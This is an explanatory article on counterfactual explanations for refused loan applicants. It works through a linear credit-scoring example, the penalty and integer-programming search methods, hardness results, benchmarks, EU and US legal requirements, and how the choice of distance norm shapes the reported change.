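# Counterfactual explanations for unfavourable automated decisions: the optimisation problem and its distance functions

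## What a counterfactual explanation tells a person who has been refused

A counterfactual explanation is a short statement that names a change in a person's data that would have led the same automated system to decide the other way. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or a treatment, and people who are refused often want to know why. The usual example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

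A counterfactual explanation gives a person refused a loan one or more facts about themselves, an altered version of those facts, and the decision the bank's model would have made with the altered version. It doesn't describe the model. The altered version has to be found by a search, and for most refusals a search would turn up many true explanations. One might change the applicant's income, another their debt, and another a bit of both. Which one the applicant hears depends on how the search measures the distance between the real person and the altered one.

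### One refusal, worked by hand

A model reads a person as a list of measurements, its features. Take an invented loan applicant with three of them: an income of £30,000, debts of £15,000 and 4 late payments on file. Write x for this person's actual data, the factual. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse", and many classifiers do so in two steps. They first compute a number, the score f(x), and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose the lender's rule, with money in thousands of pounds, is

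f(x) = 0.3 + 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.30 × late payments

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.04 to the score, each £1,000 of debt takes away 0.10, and each late payment costs 0.30. The applicant's score is

0.3 + (0.04 × 30) − (0.10 × 15) − (0.30 × 4) = 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −1.2

so the lender says no, and the applicant is 1.2 points short.

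The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from no to yes. Here it is a flat surface in three dimensions, made up of every combination of income, debt and late payments that scores exactly 0. The applicant's data, x, lies on the refusal side. A counterfactual, x′, is a version of x altered so that the same rule would accept it, and the change is δ = x′ − x.

This rule is simple enough that we can use division to find the counterfactuals that change a single feature. Closing a gap of 1.2 takes 1.2 ÷ 0.04 = 30 more units of income, 1.2 ÷ 0.10 = 12 fewer units of debt, or 1.2 ÷ 0.30 = 4 fewer late payments. Combining smaller changes to more than one feature can also close the gap.

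| Profile | Income | Debt | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant (x) | £30,000 | £15,000 | 4 | −1.2 |
| Higher income | £60,000 | £15,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Lower debt | £30,000 | £3,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean record | £30,000 | £15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of each | £30,000 | £9,000 | 2 | 0 |

Every row below the first gives a true sentence of the form "had your data looked like this, we would have approved the loan", and infinitely many other rows would too. For a neural network, the counterfactual can't be found by division, so it has to come from a numerical search for the nearest accepted input.

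### The definition and its three aims

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of what score a system returned because certain variables had certain values, and what score it would have returned if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same. In the applicant's case, the lender's system returned −1.2 because the file showed 4 late payments, and it would have returned 0 with no late payments and the same income and debt. Ideally, they add, the statement changes as little as possible and so describes a "closest possible world".

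Counterfactual explanations draw on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in *Counterfactuals* (1973) when a sentence such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" is true. Roughly, his answer was that it is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours in which someone strikes it. A counterfactual explanation starts instead from the outcome (the bank approves) and searches for the nearest world that produces it. Both need a way to rank worlds by closeness. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have never agreed on one, and they let the choice depend on the case.

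*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* adapts a test from the theory of knowledge, which asks whether a person who knows something would have stopped believing it had it been false. The paper's version is "If q were false, S would not believe p". When this holds, q counts as an explanation of S's belief, even if the belief isn't sensible. If someone trusts a stranger more because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign truly explains the trust. In the same way, a refused loan applicant learns how the lender's rule responds to late payments, but not whether people who pay late really default more often.

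According to Wachter and colleagues, such a statement should help a person understand why the system reached its decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what could change to get a better result under the current model. From the sentence about late payments, the applicant learns that the record was enough to cause the refusal. If the late payments belong to a namesake, the applicant also learns which entry to dispute, and that a correction would reverse the refusal. If the record is accurate, the applicant has something to aim for.

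When a counterfactual changes a feature that nobody can alter, it can support a complaint but is useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam marks, using data known to produce biased models. They then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. With the distance function they recommend, the counterfactuals for both Black students included a change of race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. The Black students could not act on this, but it is about the most useful thing they could receive as grounds for a complaint, since it shows that the prediction depended on race. The paper points out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, because it reports only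 some of the facts on which the decision depended.

A single counterfactual may accurately describe a change that would have reversed the decision, but one the person cannot make. Changing a different feature, one within their control, might also have reversed it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied counterfactuals rather than only the closest.

### How it differs from opening the model or ranking the features

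Most work on explaining machine learning tries to convey what happens inside the model, or to build a simpler model that imitates it. Wachter and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from both, because counterfactuals describe how the decision depended on external facts without revealing the model's inner workings. This difference hardly matters for the invented lender, whose whole model is four numbers. An applicant who is comfortable with arithmetic could use the formula to work out everything in the table. But by 2017, leading neural networks had more than ten million parameters. A borrower would learn nothing from being given those, and disclosing them would expose what lenders regard as trade secrets.

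A ranking of features looks closer to what the applicant needs. Measured from a baseline of zero, debt lowers this applicant's score by 1.5 points and late payments lower it by 1.2, while income raises it by 1.2, so debt ranks as the most harmful feature. But the ranking does not show how far the debt would have to fall, or that a clean payment record would have been enough even with the debt unchanged. For complex models, the common technique fits a simple model that approximates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Wachter and colleagues show that the importance it assigns to a variable can vary widely with the size of that neighbourhood, even when there is only one variable.

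Counterfactual explanations are brief, but they leave out information. An applicant who is told only about late payments doesn't learn that debt lowered their score more. They could have learned this from the scoring formula or a ranking of the factors.

### An accepted profile is not yet advice

"You would have been offered a loan" describes a decision already made, but a refused applicant will tend to hear it as a promise about the next one. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate two questions that much of the literature conflates. The first is what profile would have led to the loan, and they call an answer to it a contrastive explanation. The second is what actions would have led the person to develop that profile, and they call an answer to it a consequential recommendation.

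The table shows only which profiles would be accepted. It lists an income of £60,000 but not how someone earning half that could reach it. It also lists zero late payments, but the applicant cannot undo past ones and can only wait for them to drop off the file. Someone who borrows another £1,000 while waiting will score 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.1 and be refused again. The lender's statement was true, but it held all other features constant.

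According to Karimi and colleagues, explaining a refusal and recommending an action also require different knowledge. Finding an accepted profile requires knowing only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Recommending an action requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, because the inputs can influence each other. For example, a new job could affect both income and debt. Karimi and colleagues surveyed more than fifty technical papers and found that the vast majority produce explanations rather than recommendations, although several derive actions directly from the explanation, as if a person could change each feature separately. Among these they cite Wachter and colleagues, whose paper promises advice on how to change one's situation but argues that counterfactuals can be useful without causal models.

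The method's history helps explain how the two questions came to be merged. An early forerunner, by David Martens and Foster Provost, looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as "adult". For a document, the altered input and the action are the same thing, because one simply deletes the words. Data-mining researchers had also studied inverse classification, the search for feature changes that move a case into a wanted class. Berk Ustun and colleagues then focused on the affected person in their work on actionable recourse, where recourse means a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing things they can act on. A counterfactual about a feature outside their control gives them no recourse. The word "recourse" is now used for most of the field.

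### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this fell short of a binding right to have an individual decision explained, since the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. The Court of Justice has since gone further. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be an Article 22 "decision" when the lender relies heavily on it. In a later case (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun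 & Bradstreet Austria. The Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that providing only an algorithm is not enough. It adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The Court thus treats counterfactual information as a suitable way to meet the duty, but does not require it or specify which variation to report.

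Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. This year's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but provisions it did not postpone kept the August date, according to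 A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 gives a right to the affected person rather than setting a technical obligation, which suggests that it already applies, but the main rules for the systems it covers do not start for another year.

American law requires something closer to a ranking of factors. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without "too short". One method it accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just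 passed. A notice to the invented applicant could therefore read "debt; late payments" and contain no figures. The bureau withdrew its two circulars on algorithms and refusal notices in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but those only interpreted the rule. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 narrowed protections against discrimination, and civil rights groups are challenging them in court, but the amendments did not change the notice requirements. Colorado will go somewhat further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and give them a way to correct mistakes. That would help an applicant whose file wrongly includes a namesake's late payments, but an applicant with an accurate file would still not learn what score a smaller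 debt would have earned.

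## The search written as an optimisation problem

To choose one answer from all the accepted profiles, the lender needs a rule. The usual one is to take the profile nearest to the applicant:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in X, subject to f(x′) ≥ 0

The objective is to minimise the distance d. The validity constraint, f(x′) ≥ 0, excludes any profile that the lender would still refuse, however close it is. The search space, X, is the set of profiles from which x′ may be chosen. X can include every combination of numbers, but in practice it excludes impossible data, such as 2.5 late payments, and often profiles that would require changes nobody could make.

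For simplicity, suppose only the debt may change, and the distance is the size of that change in £1,000s divided by 5. The nearest accepted profile then has a debt of £3,000, at a distance of 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4.

### Hitting the threshold or clearing it

Many papers write the constraint as an equality, f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a target score. For a refused applicant whose features can take any value, the equality with y′ = 0 and the inequality f(x′) ≥ 0 usually give the same answer. If the nearest accepted profile scored above 0, moving it slightly towards the applicant would produce a nearer profile that still passed.

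When features change in discrete steps, an equality constraint can reject a change that the lender would approve. A second applicant who earns £31,000 but is otherwise identical to the first has a score of −1.16. Clearing three late payments raises the score to −0.26, and clearing all four raises it to 0.04. The lender would approve the applicant with no late payments, but an equality constraint with a target of 0 rejects this solution because no whole number of late payments gives a score of exactly 0.

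An equality constraint also produces odd explanations for people past the target. Two of the five law students for whom Wachter and colleagues generated explanations already had above-average predicted grades. Because the search required a prediction of exactly the average, the explanation for one of them was that an entrance exam mark of 34.0 instead of 39.0 would lower the prediction to the average. If the constraint had been "at least average", the nearest valid profile for both students would have been their own.

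### The penalty form

The optimisers that train neural networks work best on a single quantity with no side conditions. Wachter and colleagues therefore moved the constraint into the objective:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily missing the target counts against a small distance. The inner maximum over λ enforces the constraint. If x′ misses the target, the squared miss is positive, so the total grows without limit as λ increases. If x′ hits the target, the first term is zero for every λ, and only the distance remains. The outer minimum is therefore reached at the nearest x′ that hits the target exactly, provided that one exists. This is the equality version of the constrained problem.

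Because λ cannot be raised to infinity in practice, the search increases it in steps. It starts from a random x′ and a modest λ, adjusts x′ until the total stops falling, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Adjusting x′ is like training a model, except that the search changes the input data and keeps the model's weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the model did about equally well.

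With a complicated model, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The 2017 paper's remedy is to run the loop from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Restarting makes no difference for the invented applicant, because the score is linear and the objective has a single minimum that every start reaches.

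### A finite weight leaves the applicant refused

Write r for the reduction in the applicant's debt in £1,000s, so that δ = −r. The score after the change is 0.1r − 1.2, the distance is 0.2r, and the target is 0. For a fixed λ the loop minimises

λ(0.1r − 1.2)² + 0.2r

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2λ(0.1r − 1.2) + 0.2 = 0, and therefore

0.1r − 1.2 = −1/λ

The left-hand side is the new score, so at the optimum the applicant scores −1/λ, which is below 0 for every finite λ. The corresponding reduction in debt is r = 12 − 10/λ. When λ is below 10/12, or about 0.83, this formula gives a negative reduction, meaning more debt. That would worsen both terms, so it is best to leave the debt unchanged.

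| Penalty weight λ | Debt in x′ | Score | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £15,000 (no change) | −1.2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | £13,000 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | £4,000 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | £3,100 | −0.01 | 2.38 | 2.39 |
| Explicit constraint | £3,000 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The search falls short because the penalty squares the gap between the score and the target. Close to the boundary the squared gap is tiny, so at λ = 10 the last £1,000 of repayment adds 0.2 to the distance and removes only 0.1 of penalty. If raising the score by one point adds p units of distance (here, 2), the search stops p/(2λ) short of the target. A weight that nearly closes the gap for one applicant can therefore leave a wide gap for another whose features are harder to change.

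This matters beyond the worked example because many implementations never raise λ. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives three reasons why a fixed weight is common: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact constraint may have no solution, and λ is easy to interpret as a trade-off. But a lender that fixed λ at 10 and skipped the final check would wrongly tell the applicant in the example that a debt of £4,000 would have been enough.

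One fix is to set the target above the threshold. With a target of y′ the search ends at y′ − 1/λ, so at λ = 10 a target of 0.1 ends exactly at 0. But the right amount to add depends on p, which varies between people and is not known in advance for a complicated model. If the target is too high, the applicant is told to make a larger change than necessary. At the same λ, a target of 0.2 gives a debt of £2,000, £1,000 lower than necessary.

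Another fix replaces the squared error with a hinge loss, λ × max(0, −f(x′)), which is zero for any accepted profile and grows linearly as the score falls below the threshold. Each £1,000 repaid removes 0.1λ of penalty and adds 0.2 of distance. If λ is above 2, the best answer is to repay until the score is exactly 0. If λ is below 2, the best answer is again no change. The hinge loss therefore gives the constrained answer at a finite weight, but it has a corner at the boundary, and gradient methods tend to oscillate across it.

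The third repair is to keep the constraint explicit and use a solver that can handle it. It still helps to require slightly more than the threshold, because rounding can turn a profile exactly on the boundary back into a refusal. With a margin of 0.01, the applicant's target debt becomes £2,900.

### The same objective as a probability distribution

Kinjo interprets stopping short as a compromise between staying near x and reaching the target, not as a numerical failure. Exponentiating the negative of the total that the penalty form minimises gives a function proportional to a probability distribution over profiles, and the distribution's highest point is the penalty form's answer. The distance part acts as a prior, a starting belief that favours profiles near x, and the loss part shifts probability towards profiles that reach the target. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a Gibbs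 posterior, and the approach generalised Bayes, because an arbitrary loss replaces the usual probability model of the data. A distance that adds up absolute changes corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at "no change", and squared straight-line distance corresponds to a normal prior.

For the applicant at λ = 10, the distribution over debt reductions is a bell curve centred on £11,000 with a standard deviation of about £2,200. Only about a third of it lies at £12,000 or more, where the lender approves the application. Kinjo states that the user specifies the prior and that it doesn't describe how the data arose, so these probabilities are not forecasts of what the applicant will do.

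The equivalence takes one line to prove, and it is useful because it lets one choose a point other than the distribution's peak. Kinjo tried the average, which did badly on a curved two-dimensional example because it fell between the places where the target was met. A risk-averse rule instead minimises the average loss in the worst tenth of cases when the person carries out the change imprecisely. In a ten-dimensional simulation, its answers stayed near the target in 97.5% of random disturbances, against 54% for direct minimisation, but they lay more than twice as far from the starting point (3.25 against 1.47).

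### When several profiles are equally near

The minimum may not be unique. If the distance is L0, the number of features changed, then the higher income, the lower debt and the clean record in the applicant's table are equally near, because each changes one feature. Ties can also occur under distances that measure the size of changes, when two features raise the score by the same amount per unit of distance. If the decision boundary is curved, two separate accepted regions may be equally far from the applicant.

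A solver will return one of these without reporting the others. That conflicts with Lewis's account, which requires the outcome to hold in *all* the closest worlds. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies this requirement literally and defines the explanation as an "or" over every nearest accepted profile. Its example has three yes/no features and, recast as lending, a rule that approves anyone who owns a home or has both a job and a guarantor. Someone with only a job is refused, and either of two single changes would reverse this, so the full explanation is "had you owned a home or had a guarantor". Listing every tie takes a lot of computation, and can be infeasible when the features are continuous.

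They propose a less demanding kind of explanation that names some features to change and some to keep as they are, and guarantees the new decision whatever happens to the rest. This distinguishes the two tied answers, because owning a home secures approval even if the applicant loses their job, while a guarantor helps only if they keep it. Both answers are one change away, so the distance doesn't show this difference, which an applicant would presumably want to know about.

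### Linear and integer programmes

Russell (2019), one of the penalty form's inventors, argues against it in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*. A counterfactual must meet its constraint to a very tight tolerance, which requires a large λ, and a large λ turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. At λ = 1,000, being £1,000 of debt away from the boundary adds 10 to the applicant's total, about four times the entire distance of 2.4, while trading a little income against a little debt along the boundary barely changes the total. An optimiser has to take steps small enough for the steep walls, so it moves slowly along the floor. The search is harder still for explanations that change few features, because their minima sit at corners of the objective, where the gradient jumps.

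Russell keeps the constraint instead. When the score is linear and the distance is a weighted sum of absolute changes, the search becomes a linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers find its true optimum. Absolute values are not linear, so the standard method gives each feature two extra non-negative variables, one at least as large as any fall and the other at least as large as any rise. Minimising their sum makes that sum equal the absolute change.

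Real credit data complicates the search because one field can mix numbers with codes. In a dataset released by the credit-scoring company FICO, the field for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or a code, such as −7 for "condition not met" or −9 for "no bureau record". Going from 7 to 8 adds a month, whereas going from −7 to −8 replaces one code with another. Statisticians usually split such a field into a number and a set of on/off switches, but a search that doesn't prevent it can then switch on several contradictory codes at once. Wachter and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their search gave students a "race" of 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed it by running the search once for each legal value and keeping the nearer result. Russell estimates that this would take about 4 million runs on the FICO data.

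His alternative is a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables act as switches that can only be 0 or 1. Exactly one switch per field must be on, and the field's number may change only when its "ordinary number" switch is on. Every solution therefore corresponds to a possible credit file. For one applicant, the programme found that the only obstacle was a missing external risk estimate, coded −9, so that person needs a corrected file but does not need to change their behaviour.

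Russell also produces several explanations per person by forbidding a change that the previous answer used and solving again. On the law school data, with a logistic regression in place of the earlier neural network, the search found that an exam mark of 33.9, an undergraduate average of 2.5, or being Black would each have turned a white student's above-average prediction into a below-average one. The nearest counterfactual for that student changes only the exam mark, so the repeated search revealed a dependence on race that one answer had hidden. Later explanations in such lists are less useful, and some on the FICO data change a dozen fields.

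### Proving that no answer exists

When a gradient search finds no acceptable profile, one may still exist where it didn't look. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wanted a method that could show a lender when its model leaves some people with no way to be approved. Their method lists the allowed changes to each feature on a grid, with a precomputed cost for each change. A 0-or-1 variable marks whether the solution uses a given grid step. The solution can use at most one step per feature, and the chosen steps must together raise the linear score above the threshold. Because the costs are computed in advance, they can be any function of the change to a feature.

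The solver then returns either the combination of changes that minimises the cost function or a proof that no combination works. In Ustun and colleagues' credit-scoring experiments, it did so in under 0.1 seconds per person. Suppose the invented applicant's income could rise to at most £40,000, the debt could fall only to £10,000, and the late payments had to stay. The best reachable score is 0.3 + 1.6 − 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the applicant has no recourse under this model. If the debt could fall to £7,000, the best score would be exactly 0 and the solver would return an answer. The proof therefore holds only for the limits set. Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits and treating a very high cost-function value as a warning that the only route is unrealistic, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

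### Narrowing down the distance with a logic solver

Both of these programmes need a linear model. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) extended exact search to decision trees, random forests and small neural networks with a method called MACE. MACE writes the model as a logical formula. A path through a decision tree becomes a chain of conditions joined by "and". A ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, becomes an "either/or": either its input is at least zero and it outputs that input, or its input is negative and it outputs zero. The condition that x′ is no further than D from x also becomes a formula. A satisfiability solver then either finds an x′ that satisfies all the formulas or proves that none exists.

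MACE uses binary search to find the minimum from these yes/no results. Suppose again that only debt may change, and that debts in the data range up to £30,000. The applicant's true minimum change of £12,000 is then a distance of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver first looks for an accepted profile within 0.5 and finds one. It finds none within 0.25 or 0.375, but finds one within 0.4375. After these four queries the minimum is known to lie between £11,250 and £13,125, and after ten the gap is about £30. For a chosen tolerance ε, the method returns a profile within ε of the best possible distance and a certified lower bound below which no counterfactual exists. The number of queries grows only with log(1/ε).

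The 2020 experiments used the Adult and Credit datasets for lending and COMPAS for bail. Each combination of model, dataset and distance used a sample of 500 people with unfavourable decisions. Compared with earlier methods, MACE reduced the average distance by 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. Those averages somewhat overstate its advantage, because one of the earlier methods simply returns the nearest real person in the dataset who got the favourable decision, and is easy to beat. Against the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues, on logistic regression with distance as the sum of changes, MACE reduced the distance by 3–5% on Adult, about 40% on Credit and 10% on COMPAS. On Adult, the integer programme returned a usable profile for only 18% of people, while MACE did so for everyone. The neural networks tested had only two layers of ten neurons, and MACE's running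 time depends directly on the solver.

Exact search has since become much more practical for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees and remain among the strongest models for tabular data. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below certain thresholds, so the model treats all incomes between two neighbouring thresholds the same, and a solver can search over intervals without losing accuracy. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, with a method based on constraint programming, a technique for problems with finite lists of options. It did best overall against three other exact approaches, including MACE, on ten datasets. They also note that quick heuristic searches regularly return changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and that these errors may be uneven, so that one refused person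 is asked for a near-minimal change and another for a much larger one than needed. The method in *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does most of the computation in advance. It converts the whole ensemble into a set of labelled boxes once, then finds the nearest box with the other label fast enough for interactive use.

### How hard the problem is in general

Finding the nearest accepted profile is easy for the lender's linear rule. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results for other models. The search is also easy for single decision trees and for models whose score only rises or only falls as each feature increases. For ReLU networks and tree ensembles it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the model's size, and most computer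 scientists believe that none exists. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that most types of counterfactual explanation are also NP-hard to compute when the classifier is an arbitrary logical formula. The difficulty can also depend on the distance function. For nearest-neighbour classifiers on continuous data, the problem is easy with straight-line distance but hard with the sum of absolute changes.

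Artelt and colleagues then proved that the penalty form is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the best for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models. Their paper attaches λ to the distance rather than the miss, so a small λ there plays the role of a large one here.

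The result is less alarming for a refused borrower than it sounds, because the proof, which starts from the logic problem 3-SAT, covers only worst cases with yes/no inputs. The problem stays hard even when the approximation may be exponentially bad, which suggests that the hard part is finding any accepted input at all. A lender that approves a good share of its applicants already has many accepted profiles to start from. Artelt and colleagues leave continuous features such as income and debt as an open question. They suggest that researchers study average cases and settle for reasonable explanations where optimal ones are too hard to compute.

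### How the methods compare in practice

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods under common conditions, with up to 50 refused people per dataset and model. The penalty method of Wachter and colleagues found a valid counterfactual for every person when the model was linear. On a neural network with two hidden layers (64 and 32 units), it succeeded for 74% of people on COMPAS and 70% on Credit. The −1/λ shortfall is probably not the cause, since the method never failed on the linear models. Local minima or flat stretches of the network's score are more likely.

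The penalty method's counterfactuals look very close to people's original data, but the averages appear to include only the people for whom it succeeded, who may well have been the easy cases. On the Credit network, its successful counterfactuals changed an average of 7.9 of 20 encoded features. CoGS succeeded for 98% of people and changed an average of only 1.3 features, but its counterfactuals were about two and a half times as far away in straight-line distance. APAS succeeded for everyone, at a slightly shorter distance than the penalty method, and took 4 seconds instead of 38. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. Most methods ran with the settings from their original papers, so tuning could change the order. The 27 methods did not include MACE or the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues, so the benchmark has no certified minimum distance to show how much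 further than necessary the other methods' counterfactuals are.

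## How the choice of norm decides what changes

Every search method a lender might use needs a distance function, and most researchers build one from a norm, which measures the size of the whole change δ as a single number. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the choice of distance significantly affects the results. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, finds that norms are still the most widely used option and that each one favours a particular type of counterfactual. For the invented applicant, the norm determines whether the lender mentions only the debt or everything on file.

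### Four measures of one change

To add pounds to late payments, we need common units. Let one unit be £10,000 of income, £5,000 of debt or one late payment (the next section covers how to choose these units). Each unit of extra income adds 0.4 points to the applicant's score, each unit of debt repaid adds 0.5, and each late payment removed adds 0.3. The applicant needs 1.2 more points.

Suppose the applicant's income rose by £20,000 and the debt fell by £5,000, which would be slightly more than enough to reverse the decision. Income changes by 2 units, debt by 1 unit and the third feature by 0 units.

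| Distance | How to compute it | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the features that change | 2 |
| L1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| L∞ | Take the largest single change | 2 |

L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of a formula that raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives L∞.

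L0 counts the changed features. It is the limit of the Lp sum (without the root) as p shrinks towards 0, because every non-zero change raised to the power p approaches 1. L0 is not strictly a norm, because a norm must double when the change doubles, and repaying £4,000 instead of £2,000 still changes only one feature. It is nevertheless a proper distance, because it is zero only between identical profiles, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third profile never makes it shorter.

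### The nearest point on a flat boundary

For a linear score, we can work out the minimum distance without a search. Write w = (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) for the points that one unit of each feature is worth, and g = 1.2 for the gap. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest number of points that a change of size 1 can add. Because the score is linear, a change t times as large in the same direction adds t times as many points. A change of size t therefore adds at most t × ‖w‖* points, and closing the gap requires

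minimum distance = g ÷ ‖w‖*

The change in the best direction reaches this bound exactly. This result predates the literature on explanations. Mangasarian (1997) used an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane, under any norm, to separate two sets of points in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*.

Each norm has its own best direction:

- Under L1, a change of size 1 does most good if all of it goes on debt, which adds 0.5 points. The dual norm of L1 is the largest weight, and the distance is 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 units, a £12,000 cut in debt with nothing else changed.
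- Under L2, the best direction changes each feature in proportion to its weight. L2 is its own dual, so ‖w‖* = √(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.71 and the distance is about 1.70. Income rises by £9,600, debt falls by £6,000, and there are 0.72 fewer late payments.
- Under L∞, a change of size 1 can move every feature by a full unit, which adds 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2 points. The dual norm is the sum of the weights, and the distance is exactly 1.0: £10,000 more income, £5,000 less debt and one late payment fewer.

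L0 has no such formula, because changing one feature can add any number of points. The applicant's three one-feature answers therefore all have a distance of 1.

The distances 2.4, 1.70 and 1.0 use different norms, so they don't show that the L∞ solution is the easiest. To compare the solutions fairly, we have to measure each one in every norm. All the changes below bring the score to 0.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
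|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −£12,000 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Income +£9,600, debt −£6,000, 0.72 fewer late payments | 3 | 2.88 | 1.70 | 1.2 |
| Income +£10,000, debt −£5,000, one fewer late payment | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Income +£30,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four fewer late payments | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The L2 answer includes 0.72 fewer late payments, which is impossible. Restricting late payments to whole numbers changes the answer to one fewer late payment, about £8,780 more income and £5,490 less debt, at a distance of 1.73.

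The L2 and L∞ answers are similar only because the three weights are similar. If a late payment were worth 0.03 points instead of 0.3, the L2 answer would remove 0.09 of a late payment, while the L∞ answer would still remove 1.29 and change income and debt by the same amount. L∞ measures only the largest change, so moving a feature that barely affects the score just as far does not increase the distance.

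### Diamond, ball and box

The same results can be described geometrically. The applicant is a point in a space whose axes are income, debt and late payments. The profiles within a given distance of the applicant form a solid around that point. As the distance increases, the solid grows, and the nearest counterfactual is where it first touches the decision boundary.

Under L1, the profiles within a given distance of the applicant form a diamond (with three features, an octahedron). Its corners lie along the feature directions from the applicant, so only one feature has changed at each corner. As the diamond grows, a flat boundary that isn't parallel to an edge or a face first meets it at a corner. Under L2 the shape is a ball, which has no corners and touches the boundary at the foot of the perpendicular from the applicant, where every feature that affects the score has changed. Under L∞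 it is a box, and its corners are the points where all the features have changed by the same amount. Under L0, with three features, the profiles within distance 1 form three infinitely long lines through the applicant, one per feature, and each line crosses the boundary somewhere.

Because the L1 ball has corners, a small change in the model can make the L1 answer jump. If the lender retrained its model and a unit of debt became worth 0.39 points instead of 0.5, the L1 answer would switch from repaying £12,000 to earning £30,000 more. The L2 answer would change much less, from £9,600 to £11,900 of extra income and from £6,000 to £5,800 of repayment.

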